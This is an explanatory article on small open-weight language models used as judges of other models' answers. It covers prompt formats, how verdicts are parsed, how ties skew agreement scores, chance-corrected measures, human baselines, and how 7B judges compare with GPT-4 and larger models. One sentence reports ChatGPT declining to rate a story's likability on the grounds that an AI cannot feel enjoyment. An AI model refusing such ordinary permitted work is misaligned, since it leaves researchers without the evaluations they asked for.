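# Small open-weight language models as judges, and how closely they agree with human preferences

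## What a language model judge is and why small open ones are used

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of a chatbot people would like better. The developer can send a few thousand requests to both versions, then either pay people to pick the better answer in each pair or have a third model, the judge, do it. The judge's picks are useful to the extent that they match the picks people would have made.

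The best-known judges are large proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which customers can use only online, through the company's programming interface (API). Since 2023 researchers have also tried much smaller models with about seven billion parameters, the numbers set in training that determine a model's output. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machine.

### What the judge receives and returns

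The judge receives one block of text, the prompt, which holds some instructions, a user's request and the answers to compare. An invented example:

> Below are a request and two answers. Choose the answer that a typical user would find more helpful. Ignore length and order. Reply with one letter, A or B.
>
> Request: How do I stop onions from making my eyes water?
>
> Answer A: Chill the onion for half an hour and cut it with a sharp knife. Less of the irritant will reach your eyes.
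>
> Answer B: Onions belong to the genus Allium, and farmers have grown them for thousands of years.

A competent judge returns the letter A. If it is also told to give reasons, it might reply, "Answer A gives two practical steps, while Answer B ignores the question. Verdict: A."

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains the prompt wording that became standard. Under this prompt, the judge must weigh six qualities (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and must not favour an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. The judge must then give a short explanation, followed by a letter for its verdict, with C for a tie. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) adds a criterion that the user writes, since someone who wants brevity may prefer a different answer from someone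 who wants detail. It sometimes also includes an example of a good answer for reference.

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same request. In direct scoring, it grades a single answer, for instance from 1 to 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints templates for both, which differ mainly in the number of answers and the form of the last line. For each request, 20 chatbots make 190 possible pairs but need only 20 grades, and Zheng and colleagues considered this growth in the number of pairs the main drawback of pairwise comparison. They also noted that direct scoring can miss small differences between two answers and that its grades may shift when the judge model changes.

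Grades can be converted into comparisons by treating the answer with the higher grade as the winner and equal grades as a tie. But a comparison can't be converted into grades, because one answer can be better than the other even when both are bad.

### How a program reads the verdict

A program has to turn the judge's output into labels before anyone can count them. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) distinguishes two common ways of doing this, and the choice between them affects the figures more than one might expect.

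The obvious way to get a verdict is to let the judge write its reply and then search the text. Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to put the letter of its verdict in double square brackets, a pattern that rarely appears by accident. However, Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that models without training on evaluation data often broke the required format. For a fair comparison, they reran these models until each produced a readable score, but conceded that this was impractical for regular use.

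Newer small models are much better at giving verdicts that a program can read. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, asked sixteen models of up to 14 billion parameters whether given solutions were correct. Their parser, which tries six patterns in order of priority, could read more than 99.7% of the replies from each of the three judges with seven or eight billion parameters. They count an unreadable reply as an error, whereas a study that drops such replies will overstate the accuracy of a judge that produces many of them.

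The cheaper way skips the writing. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, take the logits of "A" and "B" at the first position of the reply, discard all the others, and convert the two into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

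Here z_A and z_B are the two logits. If they are 21.0 and 19.6, P(A) is about 0.80 and the verdict is A. Badshah and colleagues first remove the request for an explanation from the standard prompt, since a judge that follows it would begin with prose. This method always produces a valid verdict and needs only one pass through the network, whereas a written explanation takes hundreds. Researchers can also use the probability as a measure of the judge's confidence, which Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) call predictive probability in *Trust or Escalate*. In direct scoring, weighting each grade by its probability gives a fractional grade. For example, a judge that puts probability 0.1 on grade 3, 0.6 on grade 4 and 0.3 on grade 5 has a weighted grade of 4.2.

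A judge can also be given a third option for ties. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) used Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, to compare pairs of text continuations, and read its next token for "A", "B" and "C", with "C" meaning "about equally good". Phi-4 picked "C" in only 0.3% of calls, but 22.8% of matches ended in a tie because it judged every pair twice, with the texts in opposite positions (an order swap), and the researchers recorded conflicting verdicts as ties. A tie in a results table may therefore reflect conflicting verdicts rather than a judge's choice of "C".

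When a verdict is read from the first token, the model may have been about to write something else. Villuri and colleagues instructed five open judges of eight billion parameters or fewer to answer with exactly one character. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of mostly technical questions, the three judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family would have opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, in at least one of the two answer orders. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the share was under 3%. When only the labels were changed, from X and Y to 1 and 2, Qwen3-8B would have opened with a verdict on 68% of pairs, up from 51%.

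On a pair of this sort the logits still yield a letter, and about nine times in ten it was the letter of the answer shown first. Accuracy, measured as the share of verdicts matching the benchmark's labels, moved by less than a percentage point in seven of ten conditions, mainly because the judges were close to guessing on those pairs under either method. The problem is more serious for anyone who measures a judge's sensitivity to answer order or relies on its probabilities.

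Letting the judge reason first does not make the probability of its final letter a guide to how close the comparison was. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge that works this way and concluded that the verdict token only transcribes a choice already present in the reasoning. A probability of 0.99 therefore reflects how clearly the letter follows from that reasoning.

### Off-the-shelf, specialist and frontier judges

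An off-the-shelf judge is a general-purpose chat model prompted to judge without any training for the task. Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are typical small ones. A specialist judge is a model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of evaluation. An early one, PandaLM (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), is based on Meta's LLaMA-7B and outputs "1", "2" or "Tie" with a brief reason. Prometheus 2 is a later one.

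A frontier judge is one of the strongest models available at the time of a study, again made a judge only by its prompt. In 2023 the term meant GPT-4, whereas the judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) range from models of spring 2024 to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Small models have changed over the same years, so a gap between "a 7B model" and "the frontier" is hard to interpret without the names and dates of both.

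"7B" means about seven billion parameters, though people also use it loosely for slightly larger models. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end consumer graphics card with room left for the text being processed. A model of 70 billion parameters needs ten times as much. Badshah and colleagues, whose largest judge was that size, used two data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each.

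An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to download and run, though the training data may well remain secret. The downloaded file does not change until its owner replaces it, and owners who run the model on their own machine can evaluate text without sending it elsewhere. *Reliability without Validity* accessed its open models through a commercial host, and a user who does the same sends text to an outside company, as a GPT-4 customer does.

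### How GPT-4 became the default judge

Before 2023, researchers mostly evaluated generated text by counting the words and phrases it shared with a reference answer, or by asking people to rate it. Word counts are of little use when a request has many good answers. Human ratings are better, but Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, pointed out that they are hard to reproduce, because a second team can seldom hire the same raters, and raters who do return have already seen the task. After ChatGPT appeared, so many open chatbots followed that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) described new models coming out every week. LMSYS, a collaboration of students and professors from Berkeley and other universities, also had its own chatbot to evaluate.

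That chatbot was Vicuna. For its announcement, *Vicuna* (30 March 2023), the LMSYS team put 80 questions to five chatbots, pasted answers from two at a time into one prompt, and had GPT-4 score each answer out of ten. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

More careful attempts came within weeks. Chiang and Lee asked several models and three English teachers to rate the same stories from 1 to 5, using the same instructions. ChatGPT sometimes declined to rate how likable a story was, saying that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, and the researchers had to regenerate the reply. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated a pool of annotators with thirteen combinations of models and prompts, at a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers. For training data, they also flipped a quarter of the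 verdicts at random, because real annotators are inconsistent and a simulation without that noise led to different conclusions about training methods.

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and published the first systematic study of it. They expected strong chat models to share people's preferences because developers often trained them on human feedback, and they found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. That October, *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) described using a powerful proprietary model as an evaluator as "the de facto standard". The following year, Jung and colleagues opened their paper with the task of evaluating a million pairs of model outputs, far too many for human annotators, and gave the common solution as "just ask GPT-4".

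### Why people wanted smaller, open judges

Zheng and colleagues had already listed an open-source judge as future work. Cost was one reason to build one. The 2023 *Prometheus* paper estimated that using GPT-4 to grade sixteen models on 1,000 test items would cost over $2,000, a significant expense for a university group, though perhaps not for a company. Developers also usually repeat the evaluation for each new version of a model.

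Privacy matters more to some users. PandaLM's developers wanted to avoid leaking data through an API, and *From Text to Voice* (2026) tested open Qwen3 judges for organisations that cannot send customer data to outside services. Such users may be unable to use a frontier judge, however good it is, and have to choose between a model they can host and human readers.

Scientists object that judgments from proprietary models are hard to reproduce. A supplier can change or withdraw a model at any time, and other teams then cannot repeat the measurement. Zheng and colleagues cautioned that their sample judgments, made with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, might not be fully reproducible with later versions. Even an unchanged model can give varying outputs through an API. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that a temperature of zero, the setting that always picks the most likely token, should in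 theory give identical outputs, but that the way a server groups requests and rounds numbers may still introduce differences. Rounding still occurs with downloaded weights, but the user can control the software and hardware that cause it.

The last motive is independence from companies like OpenAI. Kim and colleagues objected in 2023 that relying on GPT-4 put fair evaluation, a core tenet of academic work, under the control of a for-profit company. The early specialist judges only partly solved this problem. Their users no longer depended on OpenAI's servers, but PandaLM was trained on 300,000 verdicts from GPT-3.5 and the first Prometheus on 100,000 pieces of feedback from GPT-4, so both learned to judge answers by the standards of OpenAI's models.

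These advantages matter little if the small judge picks different answers from the ones people pick. Where several people have labelled a pair, Jung and colleagues use the verdict most of them gave, the human majority label, as the standard. A judge may meet that standard easily when one answer is plainly bad and miss it when both are decent. Its score may also depend on how a study treats ties. Saying only that small judges are, or are not, "as good as GPT-4" leaves out these differences. A more useful comparison specifies on which pairs, by which measure and by how much a 7B judge falls short of a frontier judge in matching people.

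## How agreement with human labels is measured

Many published agreement figures for small judges are based on three collections of human verdicts: Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and the test set of Auto-J, a specialist judge. They differ in who voted, how many people voted on each pair and what voters could do when neither answer seemed better. These differences can change a judge's agreement score more than replacing a 7B model with GPT-4 does.

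### Three sets of human verdicts

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a request and receive answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. A visitor who can't decide may keep chatting or press "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024, LMSYS had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. Nobody pays the voters or checks their qualifications, and LMSYS expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. Each pair of answers gets one vote, from the person who wrote the request.

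To check these votes, LMSYS had graduate students relabel a random sample of pairs, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of pairs. They agreed with each other on 90% of pairs when GPT-4-Turbo faced the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and on 79% when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. LMSYS thought the students agreed less with the voters than with each other mostly because some voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

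MT-Bench is smaller and more controlled. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and gave each question a follow-up. For one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with A. Six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes comparing the answers. Some pairs of answers received several votes, so researchers can also measure how often people agree with one another.

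The third collection is the test set from *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters. It contains 1,392 pairs of answers, 24 from each of 58 scenarios, such as writing an email or summarising a text. The scenarios are kinds of task, though later papers sometimes call them prompts. The labels come from seven public datasets, including Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, and from the researchers themselves where a scenario had too few labelled pairs. The first answer wins on 520 pairs, the second on 499, and 373 are ties. Because this test set shares sources with the other two collections, a good result on it is not fully independent evidence for a judge that has already done well on them.

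### The agreement rate and what guessing would score

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict equals the human label:

A = (pairs on which judge and human label match) / (all pairs counted)

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that the judge and a human voter give the same verdict on a randomly chosen pair. If several people voted on that pair, the voter is chosen at random from among them.

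A judge that picks at random between two answers agrees with the human labels half the time, on average, when there are no ties. One that picks at random from "A", "B" and "tie" agrees one third of the time, whatever the mix of labels. Agreement of 54% is therefore poor with two labels and moderate with three. Always choosing the first answer gives a different baseline, which would be 37% on Auto-J's test set, ties included.

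Some studies use a stricter measure. Li and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and credited it only if both verdicts were right. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would succeed on one pair in nine, so LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's score of 29.0% was well above chance, even though it was below the one third expected from guessing a single verdict.

The agreement rate also depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of pairs when the two models were closely matched and on nearly 100% when one was far better. Chatbot Arena has more hard pairs because LMSYS shows visitors closely matched models more often. This alone makes agreement rates from different collections hard to compare.

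### What ties do to the score

Suppose people label 1,000 pairs and call 300 of them ties. A judge that never outputs a tie agrees with the labels on 525 of the other 700. It scores 75% if the researcher leaves out the ties, but 52.5% if the researcher keeps them, because every tie then counts as an error. In general, if a share t of the labels are ties, a judge that never outputs a tie and has accuracy a on the other pairs scores (1 − t)a with ties kept, so its score can't exceed 1 − t. On Auto-J's test set, that limit is 73.2%.

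The share of ties depends partly on the instructions. Zheng and colleagues asked their labellers to use the tie button sparingly, while Chatbot Arena offers two buttons for voters who have no preference.

Figures for GPT-4 on Auto-J's test set show how much the treatment of ties matters. All of them concern models from 2023 and 2024.

| Study | Judge | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
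| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4-1106 | Human ties left out | 83.12% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4-1106 | Human ties kept; equal grades count as "tie" | 52.80% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4-0613 | Human ties kept; verdict must be right in both orders | 61.9% |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Human ties kept | 63.2% |

In the second row, GPT-4 scores slightly lower than Mistral-7B, which scored 53.88% under the same rule. With ties left out, however, Mistral-7B scored 60.94%, about 22 points below GPT-4. The second-row comparison alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that a free 7B model judges as well as GPT-4.

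The reversal comes from the way Kim and colleagues let judges declare a tie. They had each judge grade the two answers separately from 1 to 5, recorded equal grades as a tie, and used the pairwise verdict only where the grades differed. Their percentages imply that GPT-4 picked the right answer on 847 of the 1,019 pairs that humans did not label a tie. If the researchers had kept those choices and marked every human tie as an error, GPT-4 would have scored 60.8% across all 1,392 pairs. Under the equal-grades rule it was right on only 735 (52.8%), a net loss of 112 correct verdicts. Mistral-7B rose from 621 correct verdicts to 750. Claude 3 Opus nearly matched GPT-4 on the pairs without human ties, at 82.92%, but reached 60.70% with ties included. Scores with ties therefore reflect how readily a model gives two answers the same grade, as well as how well it tells them apart.

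Jung and colleagues suggested that the tie label might explain their low figure of 63.2%. The prompt in their paper offers only "A" and "B". If their judge also couldn't choose a tie on this dataset, 63.2% corresponds to about 86% of the pairs not labelled as ties, which is close to what Kim and colleagues found.

"Ties excluded" can also mean two things. Kim and colleagues dropped the pairs that people had called ties. Zheng and colleagues also dropped pairs that the judge called ties, including any on which its verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Under this second convention, a judge that is inconsistent on hard pairs isn't scored on them. Of about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena, the convention kept 1,944 for GPT-4, 1,475 for Claude-v1 and 1,567 for GPT-3.5. On those votes, the judges agreed with people 87%, 84% and 83% of the time. With all ties kept, GPT-4's lead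 was wider, at 64% against 53% for Claude-v1 and 54% for GPT-3.5.

The most informative figure for comparing small judges with large ones is accuracy on all pairs where people picked a winner, with the judge required to pick one too. It does not measure whether a judge can recognise a tie, which matters to a developer checking whether a new version of a chatbot is any different from the old one.

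### Correlation and chance-corrected measures

Studies of direct scoring usually report a correlation instead of an agreement rate. The most common is Pearson's, which measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is the judge's grade for an answer, y is the human grade, and the bars mark averages. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. If people grade three answers 3, 4 and 5 and the judge grades them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each of the judge's grades is one point below the human grade. That may be acceptable for choosing the better answer, but not for publishing every answer graded 4 or above.

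On FLASK, a benchmark of 2,000 answers with human grades, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4-1106's grades had a correlation of 0.679 with the human grades, while Mistral-7B's had a correlation of 0.377. These correlations can't be converted into the share of answer pairs on which a judge agrees with people. Mistral-7B's correlation on FLASK rises to 0.448 when GPT-4-1106's grades replace the human ones, and the study's other three direct-scoring benchmarks have grades from proprietary models only. A high correlation with GPT-4 therefore does not show how closely a judge agrees with people. Other papers correlate whole rankings of models, where errors on single pairs can cancel out.

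Chance-corrected measures deal with another weakness of the agreement rate. Suppose 90% of the solutions in a test are correct. A judge that approves everything has 90% agreement and no skill. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example it is also 90%, so kappa is zero. The correction adds little for pairwise comparison without ties, because the better answer comes first about as often as second. Aₑ is then one half and kappa is 2A − 1, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5.

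Correcting for chance agreement is more useful when there are three labels. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. Part of that drop occurs because random guesses match less often when a tie is a third option. Correcting each figure for random guessing gives 0.70 and 0.49. Most of the gap remains because GPT-4 and people differ over when two answers are equally good.

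Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with graded scales, where it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a 2025 recommendation by Haldar and Hockenmaier to make alpha the main reliability measure for judges because it accounts for chance. The study compared one model judge with another, so its agreement figures measure consistency between models, not agreement with people.

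Alpha can also mislead when nearly all items have the same grade. The expected disagreement is then so small that a few deviations push alpha towards zero or below, so a low alpha on such data doesn't show that the judge was guessing.

### The human ceiling

People disagree among themselves, so no judge can agree with all of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's agreement with people to the rate at which two people agreed with each other. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, these rates were 85% and 81%. This comparison is the source of the common claim that GPT-4 judges as well as a human does.

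Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other makes the judge look better than it is, as Zheng and colleagues explained in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so agreement between people is one third. A judge that picks A, the majority choice, agrees with two of the three voters and scores two thirds, even though it made the same choice as the first two voters. It scores higher because only one of its three comparisons is with the dissenter, while two of the three pairs of voters include the dissenter.

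A fairer standard is how often an individual voter matches the human majority label. On the first round of MT-Bench questions, excluding ties, individual voters matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 85% of the time. By this standard, GPT-4 was five points below the typical voter instead of four points above. The 90% slightly overstates human agreement because each voter's own vote helped form the majority.

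Some of the disagreement reflects carelessness. When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A fluent argument may instead have persuaded them, and the experiment did not show anyone an equally fluent argument for the other side. But much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone were careful. LMSYS found that its experts differed mostly over requests with no single correct answer, where either choice was defensible.

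### What one noisy vote does to a comparison

Jung and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena and Auto-J's test set provide only one human label per pair. The human majority label on these two datasets is therefore one person's vote, which affects measured agreement.

Let p be the probability that the judge picks the answer most people would prefer, and q the probability that a single voter does. Assume for the moment that the two make their errors independently. They agree if both match the majority, which has probability pq. They also agree if both miss it, because there is only one other answer to choose, and this has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected agreement is therefore

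A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

Each point of p adds only 2q − 1 points to the measured rate, so the gap between two judges shrinks by that factor. Some evidence on the size of q comes from Jung and colleagues, who collected three to five new votes on each of 600 Arena pairs. On average, the majority answer received 82% of the votes on pairs their system had declined to judge and 90% on the others. These shares are probably too high because each pair had so few voters, but 0.85 is a reasonable value of q for illustration.

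At q = 0.85 the formula becomes A = 0.15 + 0.7p. A judge that always matches the majority scores 85%, one that matches it on 90% of pairs scores 78%, and one that matches it on 75% scores 67.5%. The 15-point difference between the last two judges therefore shrinks to 10.5 points in their scores. A judge that guesses at random still scores 50%. If a 7B judge scores seven points below a frontier judge on Chatbot Arena, the difference in how often they match the majority would be about ten points.

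The formula assumes that the judge and the voter err independently, which is probably false because some pairs are harder for both. Suppose that on half the pairs everyone agrees and the judge is right 95% of the time, while on the other half the voter matches the majority with probability 0.7 and the judge with probability 0.6. On average q is 0.85 and p is 0.775, for which the formula gives 69% agreement. The actual rate is 74.5%, because the two tend to err on the same pairs. A shared preference for longer answers would have a similar effect. The formula still shows how noise shrinks the differences between judges, but using it to infer p from a published rate is risky. With q at 0.85, GPT-4-1106's 83.12% on Auto-J's decided pairs would imply 97% agreement with a majority vote that was never taken.

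A single vote can also be a better reference than a majority label, because the Chatbot Arena voter wrote the request and knows what they wanted, while a panel of strangers can only guess. Someone building an assistant for individual users may care more about that voter's preference than about the majority's.

### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, propose a way to tell whether a judge matches people or only appears to because people disagree. They first sort the items into groups with high, partial and low human consensus. Within each group, they measure how well the judge agrees with the pooled human label, in their case the median grade. They then remove each rater in turn and measure how well that rater agrees with the pooled grades of the rest. This tests the judge and the held-out rater in nearly the same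 way, on the same items.

He and colleagues applied this to three collections of grades from software engineering, with three to nine raters per item. In one, six people graded how well 400 commit messages (short notes that programmers attach to a change) explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where the raters agreed least, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled grade was 0.63 and a held-out rater's was 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. The usual comparison would have shown GPT-4 beating the humans, because it sets the 0.63 against the alpha among the raters, which was only 0.40.

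Matching the targets doesn't remove every distortion. Items land in the low-consensus group because these particular raters happened to disagree on them, so the selection itself lowers the raters' measured agreement, while an outsider's grades play no part in it. To test for this, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the remaining raters' grades to identify contested items. On summaries of computer code, this human "judge" led the other raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, similar to GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead of 0.43 for both. A claim that a model outperforms people on disputed items needs this control to be credible.

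Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, though in two of them the gap was small or could have been chance. Three frontier judges from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better, which casts doubt on the assumption that newer models have reached human parity. The judges were grading code and documentation, so the result may not carry over to preferences between chatbot answers.

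Human-Ceiling Agreement, from He and colleagues, summarizes agreement in one number. It takes the average distance between the judge's grade and each individual human grade, and rescales it so that 0 matches a random grader and 1 matches the typical distance between two people. Each item is weighted by how much closer people are to one another than a random grader is to them, so disputed items count for little or nothing. On 124 code snippets rated for readability, Mistral 7B scored 0.61 (uncertainty range 0.39 to 0.89) and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.85 (0.69 to 1.02). These ranges overlap too much to rank the two models with any confidence. People agreed so little about readability that random grades were almost as close to people's grades as those were to each other.

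The weighting would heavily discount pairwise votes. With four voters and a balanced mix of labels, a pair of responses that split them three to one would get zero weight, because half of all pairs of voters disagree, which is the rate expected by chance. The comparison with a held-out person is more practical, but He and colleagues say it needs at least four raters per item. Chatbot Arena and Auto-J's test set have only one, so both would need new votes.

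## Agreement of off-the-shelf 7B judges with human labels

When people preferred one of two answers, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer 61% to 76% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the larger judges in the same studies scored 72% to 91%. The gap between small and large judges depends heavily on the data. Mistral-7B trailed GPT-4 by 10 percentage points on one set of human labels and by 24 on another.

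### Small judges beside GPT-4 and larger open models

Most of the direct comparisons come from three studies already introduced, and two more add results on ties and other languages. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) measured how agreement grows with judge size, and *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages. The table compares each small judge with a GPT-4 model in the 2024 studies and with the best larger judge in the others. The years in brackets are the models' release years.

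| Study | Human labels | Ties | Small judge | Agreement | Larger judge | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | MT-Bench | Left out | Mistral-7B (2023) | 63.8% | GPT-4-1106 (2023) | 79.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Auto-J test set | Left out | Mistral-7B (2023) | 60.9% | GPT-4-1106 (2023) | 83.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | HHH Alignment | None in the data | Mistral-7B (2023) | 67.4% | GPT-4-1106 (2023) | 91.0% |
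| Jung and colleagues | AlpacaEval | Left out | Mistral-7B (2023) | 61.8% | GPT-4-turbo (2023–24) | 72.4% |
| Jung and colleagues | TL;DR summaries | Left out | Mistral-7B (2023) | 66.1% | GPT-4-turbo (2023–24) | 76.0% |
| Badshah and colleagues | MT-Bench | Left out | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 73.1% | Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 78.3% |
| Badshah and colleagues | RewardBench | Left out | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 75.7% | Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 88.1% |
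| Badshah and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Left out | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 75.1% | Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 80.2% |
| Salinas and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Kept | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 45% | Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 50% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | PRIMEAPE | Kept | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 31.7% | Gemini-2.5-Pro (2025) | 68.8% |

The Mistral-7B model tested by Kim and colleagues was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from December 2023. It also trailed GPT-3.5-Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model of the time, which scored 69.4% on MT-Bench and 72.1% on Auto-J's test set. The third collection in their study, HHH Alignment, has 221 pairs that people labelled for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. GPT-4 matched the human labels on 201 of them and Mistral-7B on 149. The researchers reran Mistral-7B until it gave a readable verdict, and a user would have to do the same to get these scores.

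Jung and colleagues found a gap of only about 10 points with the same model, Mistral-7B, on AlpacaEval (answers to open-ended requests) and TL;DR (short summaries of Reddit posts). On TL;DR, Mistral-7B almost matched GPT-3.5-turbo, at 66.1% against 66.7%. GPT-4-turbo did better than both, but it scored lower on these two datasets than GPT-4-1106 did on any of the three that Kim and colleagues used.

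Badshah and colleagues tested somewhat newer judges, having each choose "A" or "B" on 2,000 pairs from each collection. On Chatbot Arena, Qwen2.5-7B scored within about five points of a model ten times its size. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, it scored more than twelve points below Qwen2.5-32B. The study included no proprietary models, so the results don't show how Qwen2.5-7B compares with frontier models.

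Two of the studies report results on MT-Bench without ties, which allows a rough comparison. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with human labels 73.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% for Mistral-7B and 79.9% for GPT-4-1106. The prompts and samples differed between the studies, and neither study ran all three models on the same pairs. If the results were nevertheless comparable, small models would have closed more than half the gap to the GPT-4 of late 2023 in less than a year.

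### How agreement grows with size

Salinas and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on size. They gave six Qwen2.5 models the same prompt and the same number of Arena votes, 6,500, with ties kept. Agreement was 36% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 37% at 1.5 billion, 42% at 3 billion, 45% at 7 billion, 48% at 32 billion and 50% at 72 billion. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences from 1.5 billion upwards are probably real.

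Each doubling in model size added three to four points of agreement between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but only about one and a half between 7 and 72 billion. Moving from a 7B judge to a 72B judge therefore takes ten times the memory and yields five more correct verdicts in every hundred.

The 7B judge scored 45%, three points more than a rule that always chooses the longer answer. That rule scored 42% on a separate sample of 3,000 Arena votes, where picking among "A", "B" and "tie" at random scored 33%. The 3B judge did no better than the length rule. The 7B judge was not necessarily choosing by length, since two methods can reach similar scores by being right on different pairs. But a developer considering a small judge should try the length rule first, since it is free.

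Badshah and colleagues' figures, which leave out ties, show a curve whose shape depends on the data:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1% | 75.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.2% | 85.0% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.3% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.5% | 86.6% | 80.2% |

On RewardBench, going from 7B to 14B raised the score by nine points, three quarters of the total gain from 7B to 32B. On the other collections, the same step added only two or three points. A 14B model needs about 28 gigabytes for its weights. With 2,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about one point or less, so differences of one or two points between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

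Llama-3.1-70B scored below Qwen2.5-32B on two of the three collections, which shows that size is a poor guide across model families. An older comparison, from the tests by Kim and colleagues, is stronger evidence. Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in July 2023, scored 50.4%, 49.6% and 60.9% on MT-Bench at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and 45.7%, 43.3% and 50.6% on Auto-J's test set. The two smaller models did no better than guessing on either collection. Mistral-7B, released five months later, beat the 70B model on both. A 7B judge can therefore do no better than guessing or agree with people three times out of four, depending on the model and its release date.

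### Why the gap depends on the data

Part of the answer is how much room the labels leave for a good judge to stand out. GPT-4-turbo scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval, only 22 points above guessing, so Mistral-7B could not have been much more than 22 points behind unless it had done worse than chance. To allow for this, one can ask what share of the larger judge's lead over guessing the small judge keeps:

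share kept = (small judge's score − 50) / (larger judge's score − 50)

The share for Mistral-7B against GPT-4 is 62% on TL;DR, 53% on AlpacaEval, 46% on MT-Bench, 43% on HHH Alignment and 33% on Auto-J's test set. It varies less across these datasets than the raw gaps suggest.

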